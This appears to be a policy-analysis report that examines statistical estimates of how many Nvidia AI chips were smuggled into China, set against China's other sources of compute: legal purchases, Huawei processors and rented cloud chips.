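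Records of past shipments improve the count of chips in China, but American agents can't seize the chips already there. Stopping a shipment may not end the scheme behind it. Hsu's admitted conduct continued until May 2025, even though agents had detained his boards in Atlanta.

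## Statistical estimates of the total smuggled

Analysts estimate the shipments that investigators and reporters missed by starting from known cases or dealers and guessing how much smuggling each one represents. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. For all smuggling through the end of 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI estimated 660,000 H100e.

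These results are fairly close, but the analysts shared many of their inputs. The highest estimate also depends heavily on the detection rate (the share of all smuggled chips that appears in a public case or report), which nobody has measured.

### Simulation by repeated random draws

All three groups used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats one calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For example, an analyst might want to multiply the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each one sells, without knowing either number. The analyst sets a plausible range for each, and the computer picks a value from each range and multiplies them. One draw might be 60 dealers selling 900 chips each, or 54,000 chips in total. Another might be 110 dealers selling 3,000 each, or 330,000. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 draws.

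The computer then sorts the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval. Inputs such as sales per dealer often follow a lognormal curve, which has many modest values and a few very large ones, so the totals extend further above the median than below it. Epoch AI's interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Its lower end is 370,000 below the median and its upper end is 940,000 above it.

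More simulation draws give a more exact picture of what the analyst's ranges imply, but they add no information about smuggling. If the real number of dealers is outside the assumed range, the simulation will be wrong however many times it runs.

### The forecasts of 2023

Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, forecast that smugglers would bring a few hundred controlled chips into China that year. For 2025, it estimated 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, if smugglers tried to work on a large scale and governments took no new countermeasures. It put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20 percent. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) built on the same research and gave a range of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

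The later estimates for 2025 are far higher, at 216,000 chips from ChinaTalk and 280,000 from Epoch AI, and both are above the top of the 2023 interval. The Super Micro servers that prosecutors date to a few weeks of spring 2025 would hold about 16,000 chips. If prosecutors prove that part of the case, those chips alone will be almost three times the forecast for 2025.

Grunewald and Aird lowered their estimates partly because they felt that smuggling many chips would be harder in practice than it seems. If the later estimates are even roughly right, Grunewald and Aird were wrong about this, and their interval was too narrow even though its upper end was more than a thousand times its lower end.

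### Dealers and cloud companies in 2024

CNAS revisited the question in 2025 using evidence from reporters. Its model includes two routes into China. In the first, many dealers each bring in fairly small quantities through shell companies. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

The geometric mean of the two ends of each range (the square root of their product) gives about 75 dealers, each selling 130 chips a month, or roughly 1,560 a year. Together they would sell about 117,000 chips, fairly close to the published median of 140,000.

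The estimated number of dealers has some support. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70, and CNAS found a similar number in its own search. The estimate ranges from about half that number to double it.

The figure for sales per dealer is much weaker. The sales in news reports averaged only about 200 chips per dealer per year, which CNAS used as the low end of its range. If 75 dealers each sold 200 chips, the total would be 15,000. CNAS assumed higher sales because reporters had described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest sellers might have avoided reporters. Allowing for large sellers is sensible, but it means that most of the 140,000 chips in the estimate come from undocumented sales.

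In the second route, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sends 40 to 99 percent of them to China. With the same kind of midpoint, the estimate for this route is about 63,000 chips.

CNAS gave a 75 percent chance that only the dealers were working on a large scale in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes were in use, and a 5 percent chance that its whole framework was wrong. Cases made public later suggest that it gave the big buyers too little weight. Company-1 was allegedly buying for Chinese customers in 2024, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed entries make up 89 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases.

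As another check, the researchers searched Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single chips. Applying those averages to all the listings gives roughly 100,000 chips on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these figures "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips.

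It also warned that its model focuses on how smuggling could succeed and so probably understates the difficulties, which would make the estimate of 140,000 too high. The model's low weight on cloud companies would have the opposite effect.

### Extending the estimate to 2025

ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. It counted almost no smuggling before 2024, because until late 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the restricted models.

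The Super Micro charges, which added to the evidence for very large schemes, became public while the analyst was working on the estimate. Before the news, the median for 2025 was 240,000. The analyst then raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 percent to 312,000. ChinaTalk cites the jump as proof that each new piece of evidence "can wildly alter the estimate".

The total of 452,000 H100e is slightly too high on its own assumptions, because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which are slower. Epoch AI converts that year's estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower the total to about 415,000.

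The 90% interval, from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, is also crude, because it adds the low ends of the intervals for the two years (17,500 plus 176,000) and then the high ends (780,000 plus 565,000). This is right only if the errors for the two years always rise and fall together. If they are partly independent, the interval should be narrower.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways and combined the results. The first method, which it calls diversion, tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It starts with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100e, excluding attempts known to have failed.

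The simulation then reduces each case for the chance that some of its chips never reached China. For Super Micro, it draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and for Megaspeed, between zero and 50,000 chips. It also discounts for false or exaggerated reports, using a median accuracy of 80 percent and a 90 percent interval of 61 to 94 percent. Finally, it divides by the detection rate. If a quarter of all smuggling has become public, the true total is four times the public one.

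A simplified calculation, which Epoch AI did not publish, illustrates the steps using single numbers instead of random draws. It uses the middle of the range for the two largest cases and counts the rest in full.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, three quarters of 141,000 | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,500 |
| All other cases, in full | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,250 |
| Sum multiplied by 0.8 for accuracy | 153,000 |

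Dividing 153,000 by different detection rates gives very different totals.

| Detection rate | Estimated total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 60% | about 255,000 |
| 33% | about 460,000 |
| 24.5% | about 620,000 |
| 10% | about 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate using this method is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The illustration's figure at the median detection rate is somewhat higher, at 620,000. One likely reason is that the illustration counts the 30,000 H100e from smaller cases in full, while Epoch AI's model accounts for uncertainty about whether the chips in each case arrived.

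The interval is so lopsided because the estimated total rises faster as the detection rate falls. In the same illustration, lowering the rate from 80 to 70 percent adds only about 27,000 H100e, but lowering it from 20 to 10 percent adds 765,000. Most of the uncertainty about very large totals therefore comes from not knowing whether the public has seen a fifth of the smuggling or only a tenth.

The two largest cases matter almost as much. If an inventory found all of Megaspeed's missing chips outside China, the illustration's total would fall from 620,000 to about 440,000 H100e. If it showed that they had all gone to China, the total would rise to about 810,000. The disputed chips amount to 111,000 H100e, but they change the total by more than 360,000 because the calculation multiplies every alleged chip by about 3.3.

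Multiplying up from known cases is hard to defend for a case as unusual as Megaspeed's. The method treats known cases as a sample of all smuggling, so clearing Megaspeed would remove its chips from the estimate, along with more than twice as many undetected chips that had nothing to do with the company. A court finding about Hsu's 1,776 chips would change the estimate in the same way, but by too little to notice.

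### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a median of 25 percent and a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote has a median of 24.5 percent and an interval of 10 to 60 percent. The central estimate of the total smuggled is nearly the same either way, but the low end, which comes from the highest detection rate, is 190,000 H100e in the illustration under the first range and 255,000 under the second.

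Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI says that evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced its choice. It puts detection at 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and considers them a better comparison than drug smuggling because of the financial fraud involved. It also sets the rate higher than for some other illicit flows because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals.

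The comparison is reasonable but limited. Hsu and Lui left orders, bank transfers and emails, much as a fraudulent company does. But tax authorities can audit people who live in their own country and have a legal duty to file returns. Many buyers and brokers in the chip trade live where American agents can't search an office or compel a witness, which is one reason detection is uneven.

The detection rate in the model has to be the share of smuggled compute that has become public, which can differ greatly from the share of schemes detected. Suppose there were ten schemes, one with 90,000 chips and nine with 1,000 each, and investigators found only the largest. They would have detected 10 percent of the schemes but 91 percent of the chips. If large schemes are easier to find, a rate borrowed from counts of offenders would be too low and the estimated total too high.

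Cases often take more than two years to reach court, so by April 2026 many schemes from 2025 had not had time to surface. A detection rate that includes offences found after many years would therefore overstate the share of smuggling that was public by then, and the true total would be higher. However, the list includes press reports and suspicions as well as charges, and the reports and suspicions appear sooner.

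Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases amount to less than half of one percent, but the total again depends on the unknown detection rate. If half of one percent is the detected part and the detection rate is 24.5 percent, the total is about 2 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute. The two percentages have different denominators, so the match is rough, but someone could accept Nvidia's figure and still believe most of Epoch AI's.

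### From dealers to a total

Epoch AI's second method estimates resale on the grey market inside China. Like the CNAS model, it multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It uses the CNAS range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters had counted dealers that year. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which is twelve times the CNAS monthly range.

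The range of the estimate depends on whether dealers' sales rise and fall together. If one sales figure were drawn at random and applied to all 75 dealers, the total could be anything from 15,000 to 900,000 chips. If a separate figure were drawn for each dealer, the high and low draws would mostly cancel out, so the total would stay near 200,000, assuming that sales follow a lognormal curve. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow. It uses a compromise in which a market-wide shock affects all dealers and each dealer's sales vary around that shared level.

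For April to July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20, the model includes much larger dealers, with the 99th percentile at 40,000 chips a year. That range is wide enough to cover Gate of the Era, the Anhui company that reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. At the July server price, those sales would be about 6,500 chips in three months, or 26,000 a year.

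Some Chinese companies may arrange their own smuggling without going through a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers and brokers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96 percent, and scales its total up to include the rest. This adds only about 22 percent at the median, but would add 75 percent if dealers and brokers handled 57 percent.

One reason for the high share is that every known diversion case went through middlemen. This is weak support, because investigators and reporters can find cases involving middlemen more easily. A company that buys through its own shell company in Singapore leaves fewer people who could talk about it.

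Dealers also sell to one another, so multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer counts some chips more than once. Epoch AI does not describe any adjustment for these trades, so its method may overstate the total, although it may also undercount direct purchases.

### Averaging the two routes

The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages draws from the two routes, giving more weight to the diversion route because that route uses specific quantities from indictments. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale figure even though resale has less weight.

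The averaging itself causes this, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If each route gave 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 500,000, but averaging one draw from each would produce nine equally likely results with a median of 650,000. Each route would give 200,000 a third of the time and 1.1 million a third of the time, while the average would equal each of those values only one time in nine. Averaging would therefore raise the median and narrow the range without any new evidence.

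Averaging two estimates works well when their errors are independent, because the errors often offset each other. These two estimates share some of their errors. Both lists include the $103 million sale and the deals of the brokers William and Mike, and the Super Micro servers may account for much of the $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times reported.

A more cautious method would pick one of the two routes at random for each draw. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The lower end of the 90% interval would be between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower.

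One of the firmer claims in the analysis is that the true total is "almost certain" to be higher than 300,000 H100e. Each route on its own leaves more than a 5 percent chance of a smaller total, and only averaging them raises the lower end to 290,000. Without the averaging, a total above 300,000 is still likely, but not almost certain.

### How far the estimates confirm each other

Epoch AI compares its results with the other two. The table gives medians. The first row for each unit uses the CNAS estimate for 2024 and the ChinaTalk estimate for 2025.

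| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk, H100e | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100e | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The combined chip counts for the two years are greater than the sums of the annual figures because medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly. ChinaTalk calculated the 452,000 total itself, counting each chip from 2024 as one H100e.

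Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54 percent higher in compute, because it assumes that a larger share of the chips smuggled that year, about half, were B200s or B300s. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after model, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips are probably Blackwells, so the higher share is plausible.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 chip count directly from CNAS. Epoch AI says the CNAS model "strongly inspired" its resale route, and it thanks the researchers behind both earlier estimates for their comments. If the real number of dealers was half the newspapers' count of about 70, all three totals would be too high.

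Only the diversion route starts from mostly separate evidence. Its median of 530,000 H100e is between the other two totals, but it depends on the detection rate. The illustration gives about 460,000 at 33 percent, the detection rate for corporate fraud, which is almost the same as ChinaTalk's figure, and about a million at 15 percent.

Customs data offer a more independent test, though only for one country. Juniewicz, who also wrote the estimate of 660,000, found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. That gap could represent roughly 90,000 to 160,000 H100e, depending on the chips and their prices. The Super Micro servers, which reportedly went through Thailand, would add 70,000 to 141,000. Together, the two would account for about a quarter to just under half of the 660,000.

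If the median is right, the remaining 360,000 to 500,000 H100e must have reached China from other countries or under false descriptions that also misled Chinese customs. Both are possible, since the public cases include false declarations and involve Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam and the United States. But the median deserves caution because it implies that more than half the chips travelled by routes with little documented volume. Similar comparisons for other countries would be a useful check.

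### Newer cases and higher claims

Epoch AI published its estimate on April 29, 2026. Its *Changelog* (2026) shows that it added the smuggling figures to its data on Nvidia chip ownership the next day. Later figures for China's holdings from that dataset therefore include the estimate and can't be used to confirm it. In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave 660,000 as its median.

The total excludes cases that became public after April. Lui's alleged shipments would add about 8,500 H100e to the list, and the 74 servers in the Taiwanese indictment would add about 1,500. Including both in the illustration, at a detection rate of 24.5 percent, raises the total by about 33,000.

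Keeping the detection rate fixed can overstate the total when a very large case is added. The Information reported that one network moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s into China, an allegation that Reuters could not verify. If it were true, and none of those chips were already on the list, the illustration's total would rise from 620,000 to as much as 1.4 million H100e. But a discovery of that size would also raise the detection rate. If the true total had been 620,000 all along, the rate would have risen from about 25 to 56 percent.

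An analyst has to judge how much each new case reflects more smuggling and how much it reflects better detection. Cases that surprise experts by their size, as Super Micro did, are a reason to raise the estimated total. A steady run of cases like those already known more likely means that investigators are catching up.

Two higher figures appeared in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, and said the US Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. The firm did not give the number of chips, the mix of models or how it converted chips into power.

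The 1.5 gigawatts would run about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s (about 3.75 million H100e) at 1,000 watts each. Either total would be above the top of Epoch AI's interval. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of the servers, and these double the power needed per chip, the range falls to 1.1–1.9 million H100e. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026. The estimate shows that well-informed analysts consider a total above a million possible, but nobody outside the firm can check it until the firm publishes its method.

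Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, attributed to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. That is more than four times the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's own report, and it doesn't match the median the group was still giving that month. The article also puts Malaysia's imports of Nvidia AI chips in those two years at 275,000. If that figure covers everything that arrived, Malaysia could have supplied at most about a seventh of the two million chips, even if it had sent every one on to China.

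In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) gave a view on what share of China's compute comes from smuggled and rented chips combined, which is a different quantity from the number of smuggled chips.

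## How smuggled chips compare with China's other sources of compute

Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China. The rest are foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally and chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. Smuggled chips are the smallest of the four sources by median estimate, but that estimate is the least certain relative to its size.

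| Source | Median, H100e | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese designers' chips | about 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Remote access to chips abroad | about 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

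ChinaTalk calls the bottom range a 90% interval, but it is probably too wide because ChinaTalk added up the low figures and the high figures separately, as with the smuggling estimate. The total also includes chips that have since burned out.

### A third or a sixth

Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100e, which it says is roughly a third of the country's compute. That is about twice the share in the table. Epoch AI counts only chips that are physically in China, including about 1.2 million H100e that the country bought legally or made itself. ChinaTalk's figures for those two sources add up to 1.37 million, so the two groups roughly agree on how much compute was not smuggled.

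Estimates of China's compute differ on how many chips smugglers brought into the country and whether the total should include rented chips. The table combines each smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources.

| Smuggling estimate | Share of chips inside China | Share including remote access |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e | 25% | 16% |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e | 33% | 22% |

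Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 by 2.8 million gives 24 percent, but that total includes ChinaTalk's lower smuggling estimate. Replacing it with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 3.05 million and gives the 22 percent in the table. The width of Epoch AI's interval matters more than this correction, because with 1.2 million H100e of other chips in China, the smuggled share could be anywhere from 19 to 57 percent.

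ChinaTalk checked its total against a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much computing Chinese AI systems do. According to ChinaTalk, he estimated that chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, surveillance and similar uses keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users work 55 percent of the time, which implies about 431,000 H100e, and added about 128,000 for training. He then divided the sum by 20 percent, his guess at the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment, and got 2.8 million, the same as ChinaTalk's total.

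The match between the two estimates of 2.8 million is weak support, because Corvino's total depends heavily on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips were working. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The two estimates also cover different chips. Corvino's covers every chip that China has ever bought, while the other includes about a million that Chinese companies only rent. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million chips inside China, which would put the working share at 31 percent, slightly above the top of Corvino's range.

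A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If officials counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about half its 8-bit speed, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000. People outside the government cannot check which chips the figure includes.

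### Chips that China bought legally

ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal most of the sales. Much of this legally purchased compute came through two gaps in the rules. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the finished chips, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. This slowed the connections between chips enough to meet the new limits but left each chip's arithmetic speed unchanged.

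American officials had expected Nvidia to take years to design a compliant chip. Former officials told CSIS that the administration had understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not change the limits until October 2023. In the meantime, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, by ChinaTalk's count, together equivalent to about 155,000 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 159,000 H100 chips into China in 2024, almost the same amount as the legal supply that the United States had cut off. Smuggling may therefore have roughly replaced that supply, though the estimate is too uncertain to prove it.

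The H20 then became the main legal chip. China bought about 1.5 million of them before the April 2025 restriction, but each has only about 15 percent of an H200's arithmetic speed, so together they add 224,000 H100e. Epoch AI values the purchases at almost $18 billion, or more than $80,000 per H100e, while American brokers were paying about $31,000 for an H100 or H200.

Buyers accepted that price partly because the H20 was legal and partly because it has a lot of fast memory, which matters most when a finished model is answering users. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that work. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal purchases would amount to about 1.7 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled share of chips inside China would fall from 25 to 15 percent.

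CNAS (2025) found a similar difference between training and running models. It estimated that smuggled chips supplied 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the training compute China acquired in 2024, but only 6 percent (range 1 to 30 percent) of the compute for running models. Smuggling therefore probably matters more to laboratories building new models than to companies running existing ones.

### Huawei's chips from Taiwan

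Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, may have made the logic dies in most of Huawei's Ascend processors, which ChinaTalk treats as homegrown. Ascend processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese designers. The logic die is the central part of a processor, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Ascend 910B has one and the newer 910C has two.

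The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so TSMC could not make AI dies for it without a licence. TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, instead. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the die inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which said that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

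In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List, along with two dozen other Chinese companies and two in Singapore, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). The same month it issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries (chip factories) must now presume that any advanced chip they export needs a licence unless they have carried out certain checks, according to a 2026 letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee.

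Commerce also investigated TSMC, which could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Japan Times, 2025). In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable", which doesn't establish whether the company had paid anything.

It is less clear whether Commerce is enforcing the new rule. The rule refers to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration decided not to enforce, and Alper reported for Reuters that this decision created doubt about both rules. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS for a briefing on how it planned to clarify the new rule and whether it had found any diversion by companies that ignored it. He was evidently unsure whether anyone had repeated Huawei's method.

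The higher estimate of the number of dies is about 50% above the lower one. According to the South China Morning Post, Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The totals below use ChinaTalk's conversion rates of about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

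| Dies from TSMC | If Huawei used all of them in 910Bs | If Huawei used all of them in 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | about 670,000 H100e | about 770,000 H100e |
| 3 million | about 1.0 million H100e | about 1.15 million H100e |

These are upper limits, because some dies fail, assembly ruins others and Huawei may still have some in storage. Even so, a single front customer may have brought Huawei as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's total excludes this compute because it counts only cases involving Nvidia hardware.

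ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Huawei 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would require about 1.9 million dies. Two million dies from TSMC could have supplied them all. The Chinese foundry SMIC also supplies Huawei, and SemiAnalysis expects it to be able to make several million Ascend dies as its production improves. Huawei's current stock therefore probably includes dies from both foundries, but no public source gives the proportions.

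Smuggled chips are 25 percent of the compute inside China on ChinaTalk's figures, but counting TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processors raises the share that depended on evading US controls. That share would be about 44 percent if TSMC made half the dies and about 63 percent if it made all of them. The total compute in China would be the same in each case, but China could replace only the dies from SMIC without foreign help.

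### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Rented chips are probably the largest source, and they are the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's median estimate of about a million H100e comes from a simulation that adds up known clusters and multiplies the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. The largest known cluster is a site in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, but none would answer.

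*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent them out left about 16 million, removing those that cloud companies reserve for leading American laboratories left about 11 million, and sorting out the remaining unnamed buyers left 9 million.

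King thinks Chinese firms probably rent about 670,000 H100e, if the reports are accurate. That is about 7 percent of the 9 million H100e that can be rented commercially worldwide. Each additional percentage point would add 90,000 H100e, more than twice the quantity that defendants in the American smuggling cases admitted delivering or allegedly delivered.

A few contracts have public figures. ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through the provider Aolani Cloud, in a $2.5 billion deal that Nvidia and American regulators considered legal, according to The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. In December 2025, Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports.

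The two deals together provide about 127,000 H100e, more than all the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. At least 11 organisations linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad. That delay should matter little, because training needs fast connections among the chips, which a single cluster in Johor can have, and a laboratory in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for progress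 reports. Chinese limits on sending data out of the country may be a greater obstacle.

Some chips may also be in two of ChinaTalk's categories. If Alibaba turned out to be using Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips in Malaysia, about 111,000 H100e would move from the smuggled category to the rented one. The estimate of China's chip stock would shrink by that amount, but Chinese companies would have the same compute as if the chips had crossed the border.

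### Conflicting sales figures for 2026

The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI-chip market at 34 percent in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28 percent, Baptista and Pan reported for Reuters in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips among about two million shipped. However, Jensen Huang has called Nvidia's share of the Chinese market practically zero, and American officials have described exports of the H200 as minimal.

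The H200 can explain very little of IDC's figure. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before August 18, 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H200 China Shipment 2026*, a vendor's blog post that relays another site's report. If the post is right, these were the first sizeable deliveries under the new policy, and they had barely begun when IDC's period ended. They were also few compared with the roughly 880,000 less advanced chips that American chipmakers had approval to sell to China by December.

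Deliveries are low partly because Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. If all 880,000 approved chips arrived and were H200s, they would add almost twice as much compute as all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's table.

IDC's percentage is based on how many chips sellers shipped, which is a very poor measure of compute. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled B200s and B300s. If all 678,000 had been B200s, six months of shipments would equal 1.7 million H100e, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for everything smuggled through 2025. If they had all been as slow as the H20, they would equal only about 100,000 H100e.

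IDC's figures for 2025 appear to include many weaker chips. They put Nvidia's sales at 2.2 million cards, or 55 percent of the market, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC's reported 44 percent fall implies that about 1.2 million of these arrived in the first half of the year, leaving a million for the second half, when H20 sales had not resumed. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 280,000 chips. Unless that estimate is far too low, most of the million must have been cards too weak to need a licence, or H20s that dealers already had.

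Huang was therefore probably talking about advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese customers, while IDC counts a much wider range of products. Both he and the officials also benefit from a low number. Huang argues that the controls have given China's market to Huawei, and the officials want to show that allowing the H200 has not strengthened a rival. Neither his statement nor theirs is evidence about smuggling, because a smuggled chip appears in Nvidia's accounts as a sale to another country.

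The figures for Huawei are more useful because the company has fewer chip models. It shipped 572,000 processors in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The 2026 shipments would add about 190,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs and about 440,000 if they were all 910Cs. Even the lower figure exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled in all of 2024, so the smuggled share of China's new compute may be falling even if smugglers are bringing in as many chips as before.

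### What enforcement can reveal about the total

Court cases and inspections provide evidence mainly about smuggling, one of the four sources, and document only a small part of it. The deliveries that defendants admitted or prosecutors allege in the American cases come to about 39,000 H100e, or about 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. The chips in Epoch AI's longer list of public allegations would be about 15 percent of that total.

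If investigators found every smuggled chip and the total was exactly 452,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's range for all of China's compute would narrow from 1.8–4.8 million H100e to about 2.0–3.9 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from rented chips, which investigators have had little reason to count because both sides usually considered the rental legal.

Enforcement provides evidence about Chinese chips only when they depend on foreign parts. The Sophgo case became public because a private firm opened a Huawei processor, when the dies were already in China. The House committee says the evidence suggests that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea rather than China, and the Taiwanese and South Korean governments could examine their own companies' sales. An Ascend processor with an SMIC die and Chinese memory would not cross a border or need an American licence.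 The only routine public record of it would be its maker's sales reports, or a prospectus if the company sells shares.

Licensing can provide better evidence about rented chips than prosecution can. Applications under the November 2026 rule on remote access could give BIS a list of large tenants, which neither ChinaTalk nor King had, though the list would cover only suppliers that apply.

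## What the uncertainty means for checking a pledge on compute

If the United States and China agreed to limit computing power, each would need to know roughly how much the other had. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and asked how small a hidden data centre would have to be to escape notice. How much the smuggling estimates matter depends on whether a pledge limits chips, data centres or training runs.

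### What each pledge would need someone to count

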